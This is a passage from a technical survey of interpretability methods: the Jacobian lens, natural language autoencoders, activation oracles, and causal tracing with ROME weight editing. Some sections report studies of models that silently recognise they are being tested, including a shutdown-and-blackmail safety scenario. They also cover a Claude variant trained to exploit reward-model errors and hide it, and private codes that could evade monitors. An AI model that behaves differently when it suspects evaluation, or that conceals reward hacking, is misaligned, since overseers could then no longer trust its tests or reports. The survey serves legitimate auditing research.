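The average E covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on later words as well as on the next one. The lens applies the averaged matrix and then the usual final steps:

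J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens if J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose a layer stores "spider" in the second coordinate, later layers move it to the first, and the unembedding reads "spider" from the first. The logit lens misses "spider" at the earlier layer because it reads the first coordinate before the move. The J-lens detects it because the Jacobian J_ℓ includes the move.

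The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. In a question about legs, a "spider" activation makes "eight" more likely, but in most other texts it does not. Over many texts, these context-specific effects tend to cancel, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model write "spider" now or later. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the directions that remain after averaging grow from layer to layer, change little from one token to the next, and have similar effects in different contexts. A document's topic fits this description better than a word's grammatical type, which changes constantly from one word to the next.

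Neel Nanda, who co-authored the second Othello study and leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how a Jacobian differs from the tuned lens in a commentary invited by Anthropic (published in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). The tuned lens uses a trained map, which captures whatever usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, including associations that the model works out later. A Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to set off that later work, so it stays closer to what the activation contains at that point.

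Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered the concept best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. But the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best. In the Gemma example, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider". At layer 25, the J-lens showed "legs" and "claws" instead.

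### Swapping one concept for another

A readout that contains "spider" is still only a reading. To test whether the model uses the concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for another while the model ran. Each token has its own J-lens direction, a row of W_U J_ℓ. For two tokens with directions v₁ and v₂, the method finds how much of each the activation contains, c₁ and c₂, and swaps the two amounts:

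h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

The rest of the activation stays the same. This is a testing intervention, whereas the readout alone is read-only.

The central example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used in most of the experiments, answered 8. The lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer became 6.

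On 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The rate was 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the network's depth. That pattern fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. It is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the "spider" direction might already contain some "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly.

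Another swap changed a rhyme the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended the couplet with "coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

Swaps were less reliable when the researchers applied the same swap to different kinds of question. For example, they replaced France with China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens.

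One experiment used Spanish passages that never named their language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations changed its answers to questions about the language. The model identified the language as French instead of Spanish, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as its word for "hello". But with the swap in place, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

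"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. The J-lens is built from causal effects averaged over other texts, so, like a probe, it can reveal a concept the model is not using for the task at hand.

A related experiment shows that the lens can also miss information the model uses. Claude can break lines of text at a steady width, which requires some record of their length. When the model simply continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping one number for another had no effect on where it broke the line. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65.

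Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of an ordinary probe direction affects the model's answer. For the hidden step in each of 90 two-step questions, they calculated a direction by comparing average activations. They split it into the part that at most 25 J-lens directions could reproduce, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of a direction that identifies a concept well may therefore have little influence on the answer.

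### Replications on other models

An independent researcher fitted the J-lens to two much smaller and older models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and it did worse than the logit lens in almost every comparison. One test used 60 new prompts to compare how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and better at only one of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium, where its median rank was 220 against the logit lens's 221. More training text did not help. Leaving out the first tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's ranks a great deal, but it still did worse than the logit lens.

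Gurnee and colleagues had found the same weakness on Claude, and regard it as a consequence of building a lens for intermediate concepts rather than for next-token prediction. That does not fully explain the results of a second GPT-2 test, which covered predictions up to five tokens further ahead. The J-lens should have had an advantage there because it includes effects on later text, but it did worse at every distance. But neither test covered unspoken intermediate concepts or included a swap, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The results are a good reason not to treat the J-lens as a better logit lens for every model and purpose, but they do not test the main claim about larger models.

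Nanda and two collaborators did test that claim on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with mixed results:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Intended words behind typing errors | Replicated |
| Swapping an item the model was told to think of | Weak but positive effect |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better |
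| Planned rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result on two-step questions revives the simpler explanation that the timing experiment had made unlikely for Claude. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping the country may work only because it partly swaps the capital. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to rule this out, and that experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the failures on rhymes and arithmetic. He is still convinced by the main claim that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. The swaps support this claim well for Claude, but the evidence on multi-step reasoning is much weaker for Qwen.

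The J-lens's gain over the logit lens can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two on Minerva-7B by looking for tokens that the model represented but suppressed in its output. The J-lens found slightly more of these tokens at every range of depths, such as 25 against 21 in the later middle layers. In the comparison that was tested for significance, the lenses disagreed on only four cases. The J-lens was right on all four, but four cases were too few for a statistically significant difference (p = 0.125).

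### Using the lens as a detector

The J-lens has attracted interest partly because it might reveal concepts that a model doesn't mention in its output. In Anthropic's safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens when the model's output did not mention that the scenario might be a test. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them, and he expects many false alarms.

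*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested this kind of detection on a model built for the purpose. The lens was used to predict, from activations at the start of a reply, whether the model would produce a particular marker. The paper measured performance as the probability that a case with the marker scores higher than a case without it, so 0.5 is chance. Anthropic's way of reading the lens reached a median of 0.531 across four benchmarks. A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, but results ranged from 0.821 on one benchmark to near chance on another. Performance depended heavily on the choice of words, so the method still partly requires knowing in advance what to look for.

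One reader replied to Nanda's commentary by testing the lens on a Qwen2.5-7B model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only word statistics. The lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set beforehand. On control inputs with nothing hidden, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader counted as chance, so it produced few of the expected false alarms.

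### Limits of a one-word vocabulary

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which might stand for a photograph or be the first part of "photoperiodism". A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one fact or to several. In Claude, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some of the readouts from the layers in between.

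The vocabulary therefore affects what a researcher can find. Qwen's includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group noticed that tokens meaning "what does this mean" tended to appear after ambiguous sentences. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. They call the finding preliminary, and they might have missed it with an English-only vocabulary.

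Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the lens to words that span several tokens, such as "blackmail", by building directions for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that led up to it and stopped just before it, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the stopping point. The resulting directions can represent these longer words, but they are computed from activations that accompany a word, not from the effects of changing those activations, and they share some of the tuned lens's faults.

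## Natural language autoencoders: translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, so it can express relations that a list of single tokens can't. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a restricted code and rebuilds the input from that code, which in an NLA is text. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to examine Claude models before their release. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design.

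### Training on the rebuilding error

The method uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays fixed and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The second, the activation verbalizer, gets a prompt to describe a vector. The activation replaces one token's embedding in this prompt, and the verbalizer then writes a description token by token. The third, the activation reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map turns its final vector into an estimate of the original activation.

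Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, R(z) is the rebuilt activation, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Always guessing the average activation, h̄, would give an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

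The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes descriptions, and a description gets a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the original activation from it. Training makes high-reward descriptions more likely.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. A plain copy of the model writes nonsense at first because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.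 This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6 to 0.8, with a penalty for drifting far from the warm-start style. Without the warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose.

The two networks could also have developed a private code, in which ordinary words carry information that only the reconstructor can decode. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against such a code in the Claude NLAs. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in all five standard training runs on small synthetic models.

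NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is hundreds of tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the target model had received. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, and in the rest it had to give the words just before or after the activation. The researchers rescaled each activation to match the length of the oracle's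 own residual stream vector at a placeholder token, then added it to that vector.

The oracles could answer some questions unlike those in their training data. In one test, each of 20 target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle's training data included no activations from models modified in this way.

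Oracles also guess often and give no sign of how confident they are. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone, as any reader could.

An NLA needs neither labelled answers nor a question. This helps when researchers don't yet know what to ask, and it avoids the errors that can arise when a question suggests its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions changed scores by up to 10%. However, an NLA may leave out the property a researcher cares about, whereas the researcher can ask an oracle about it directly.

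### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA described the user as a native Russian speaker at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the NLA's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

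This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which makes the explanation likely, though retraining without them would be a stronger test. The NLA may not have been necessary, however. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined four published NLA case studies, including this one, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

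The audit also looked for signs that Claude recognised it was being tested without saying so. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In a transcript where Claude neither blackmailed the engineer nor mentioned being tested, the NLA's description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

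To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. One description that referred to an evaluation was enough to flag the transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates:

| Source of transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Tests of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
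| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems | 26% |
| Real use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

Claude never voiced suspicion in the destructive-coding tests. Two further checks support the measure. Steering Claude's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested moved the flagged share in the expected direction. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the flagged share fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within noise.

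The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own statements did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also object that an activation might represent only that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Such an activation would produce the same results in all these checks. The evidence therefore shows that Claude's activations distinguish tests from real use, but not that they contain a belief about being tested.

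A separate experiment tested whether an automated auditor could discover a motive that researchers had planted in a model. They had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the model that scored its answers, and to conceal this. With an NLA, the auditor discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. However, the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some information about the motive.

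### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether a description captures something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text and converted the edit into a change of activation. They used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Opus 4.6 normally completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work had found that a Claude model plans such rhymes in advance, and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The test had four steps:

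1. Take the description at the line break and replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. Run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor.
3. Subtract the first rebuilt activation from the second: Δ = R(edited) − R(original).
4. Add this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model write the next line.

The last step is

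h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h.

Reconstruction is imperfect, but subtracting one rebuilt activation from the other cancels any error they share, leaving mostly the effect of the edit. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the rebuilt one, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Replacement did work on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

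With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention succeeded in only about half of attempts, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This counts as a testing intervention because its purpose was to check the description.

A vector built from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, which could explain the result without any change to a plan. A second experiment addressed this possibility. The prompt asked for an odd number, but an instruction above it offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Adding the resulting vector produced more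 odd answers than adding a random one, although the edit named no odd number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the vector works like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the activation affects the choice but might represent the instruction or a leaning towards certain answers rather than a belief. The weaker reading is safer, especially since the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Claude's public interface.

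### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulation. For example, the description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. The descriptions are more often right about the general subject. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) quotes figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA, in which the source text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Even the false claims usually had some connection to the text.

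Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They used this finding to interpret a case in which a rigged calculator returned 492 but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that Claude had planned to deceive. They suspected instead that it had worked out 491 while reading the question, and a separate method supported this.

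Repetition across tokens is still weak evidence, because a bias learned in the warm start could also recur. The accuracy figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and nobody has measured how often claims about the model's reasoning are true.

The smaller public NLAs confabulate more. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four that Anthropic had released and found that over 75% of their claims were unsupported by the source text. Yet a language model given only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how false claims can still carry information. A text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but they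 show that the text was about someone's real name and roughly how that name sounded.

### Does reconstruction reward true descriptions?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction proves only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose a description makes two claims: that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is preparing to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first claim alone, the second could be false without affecting the score.

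Several experiments support this argument. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with a warm start made of deliberately false statements. Its FVE was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The false statements usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and another NLA, trained only on the paragraph about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A little accurate information can therefore produce most of the FVE. Training did remove useless material. When every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

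In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fits an activation. It picked the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the two descriptions differed only by a single false claim, it picked the right one 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a Qwen NLA and detected an effect on reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims, though the test probably misses some effects.

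Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training gave some incentive to make true claims, since deleting them harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. In Lek and colleagues' training runs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

A description can also be true without explaining the behaviour. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers, but renaming its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with NLAs, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the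 relevant feature and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The descriptions can still be useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essayist. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

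Part of the problem is that the loss doesn't reward some informative descriptions. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of the remaining options is still zero, so the best possible reconstruction is no better than before. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to help remove noise from a noisy activation, so knowing that the answer is left or right improves the result. On three models, Flow-NLA limited the growth of false claims while keeping most of the gain in useful information.

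Bazzani and Mossing instead reward truth directly, by adding 50 steps after normal training in which a language model checks the descriptions against the text and rewards accurate claims. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, whereas applying a similar reward throughout training mostly made the descriptions vague. They also found that after the first 100 steps of training on reconstruction, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

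## Causal tracing and weight editing: the case of stored facts

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method intended to find where GPT models store such facts, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method intended to replace a fact by changing the weights at that place. Together the methods suggested that finding where a network stores something also shows where to change it, but later experiments did not support this.

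### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

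If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored activation carries information that leads to the answer. Repeating this run for every layer and token gives a map of where that information is. The recovered share is

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of another city, and equals 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the restored run. The recovery is (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5 = 0.6, so restoring this one activation reverses 60% of the drop in score caused by the noise.

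Meng and colleagues measured probabilities instead of logits and averaged over 1,000 facts. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The effect at the subject was a new finding, and it came mostly from the feed-forward blocks, whose outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

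In a further test, the researchers restored an activation but held the later feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which must therefore have passed through those blocks. Holding the attention blocks at their corrupted values did not cause a similar loss. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recognise the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

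### Ablation and compensation

Restoring an activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to recover the answer, while ablation tests whether the model needs a component when everything else is intact. These tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer alone, ablating one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. If the model needs both heads, ablating either destroys the answer, but restoring only one recovers nothing. The form of corruption also matters. *Causal Interventions*, an online guide, warns that a head can look important when the experimenter swaps a name and irrelevant when the experimenter zeroes an activation.

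A further problem with ablation is that the rest of the network can compensate for what was removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared how much each layer's own output added to the top answer's logit with how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large, since an ablation may also disrupt later layers. In a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights, it was often smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also did so less. When they ablated middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

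Some researchers had suspected that networks learn such backups from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. This compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

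Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so dividing by its smaller size makes the other contributions larger. Researchers who treat the rescaling as a technical detail will miss this effect, which involves no backup component.

A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. *Causal Interventions* recommends comparing ablation with patching, and removing suspected backups along with the target. The six "an" neurons in Llama show why, since removing them one at a time had hardly any effect. The same caution applies when researchers use patching to check proposed circuits.

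### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues tested whether the middle feed-forward blocks store facts by editing one such block's W, the matrix that turns the block's neuron activations into its output. They treated W as a memory that maps a key, k, to a value, v = Wk. The key is the neuron activations at the subject's last token, which identify the subject, and the value is the block's output, which contains facts about it.

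To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\* by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 texts with different random beginnings.
2. Find a value v\* by gradient descent. The search looks for a block output that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*, with as little effect as possible on the outputs for other keys.

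The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The vector Λ points from the old output to the new one. The row vector (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how much of Λ is added for each key. C is the covariance matrix of the keys (without subtracting the mean), estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change for the keys most common in ordinary text. The change is a column times a row, so its rank is one.

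Meng and colleagues built a data set of 21,919 false statements, CounterFact, to test the method. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them:

| Model | New answer more likely than old | Same, with rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

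One edit changed the model's stated field for the physicist Pierre Curie to medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

These scores are generous, because an edit counts as a success when the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would write neither. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

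Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit a model's weights as a test of how it stores facts, and did not present the method as a practical tool. Others soon used it for practical editing, along with its successor MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

### Why an edit disturbs related facts

A two-dimensional example shows how an edit can spread. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that each key produces itself. The edit should make the key (1, 0) produce (0, 1). The denominator in the formula is 1, so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited matrix has (0, 0) as its first row and (1, 1) as its second.

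The key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 × (−1, 1), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If this key belongs to a related subject, the edit has altered facts about that subject as well.

The covariance matrix can shift this damage to other keys, but it can't always remove it. Suppose ordinary text uses the key (0.6, 0.8) far more often than any other. The vector C⁻¹k\* then points almost exactly along (0.64, −0.48), at right angles to the common key, so that key keeps its old value. The output for the rarer key (0, 1) changes instead, to about (0.75, 0.25). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such collisions, but they also hold many more facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes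 the side effects of edits mainly to correlations of this kind between facts inside the model.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME worked best on average in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had also found the largest average effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But the two averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

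In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this separately for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the recovery at every layer and ran ROME separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

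For many facts, the largest tracing effects were outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their changes. The edits worked anyway. At layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then calculated R², the share of the variation in editing success that each factor could predict:

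| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict, which may partly explain the tiny R². An engineer could also have ignored the tracing results and always edited layer 6 with almost no loss in score. The conclusion held for other measures of success, including rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and for other editing methods, a second data set and GPT-2 XL.

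Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped most in a task they had designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model produce the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

Hase and colleagues treat where a fact is stored and where it can be edited as separate questions, and do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing finds the activations that carry a fact while the model processes a prompt. An edit only has to change the final answer, and it may do so from a layer that played no part in recalling the original fact. Since all layers add to the same residual stream, a strong output from one might override what five or ten others contribute. This explanation is plausible, but Hase and colleagues did not test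 it.

Tracing may also be informative on a coarser scale. It pointed to the feed-forward blocks and to the subject's last token, and edits there do work better on average than edits at other tokens. The average pattern also appears in newer models, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced it in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Choosing a single layer is harder. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

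The size of the gap may depend on the model and the kind of knowledge:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in one of them, LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but much less well in another, Dream (0.33).
- In Gemma 3, a model that also processes images, layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on a detailed test of generalisation, by 75.0 to 70.9. They did worse on the matching test of leaving other knowledge alone, by 17.4 to 19.8, according to *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).
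- *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with general rules. In GPT-J, tracing effects for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for particular instances in layers 13 to 15.

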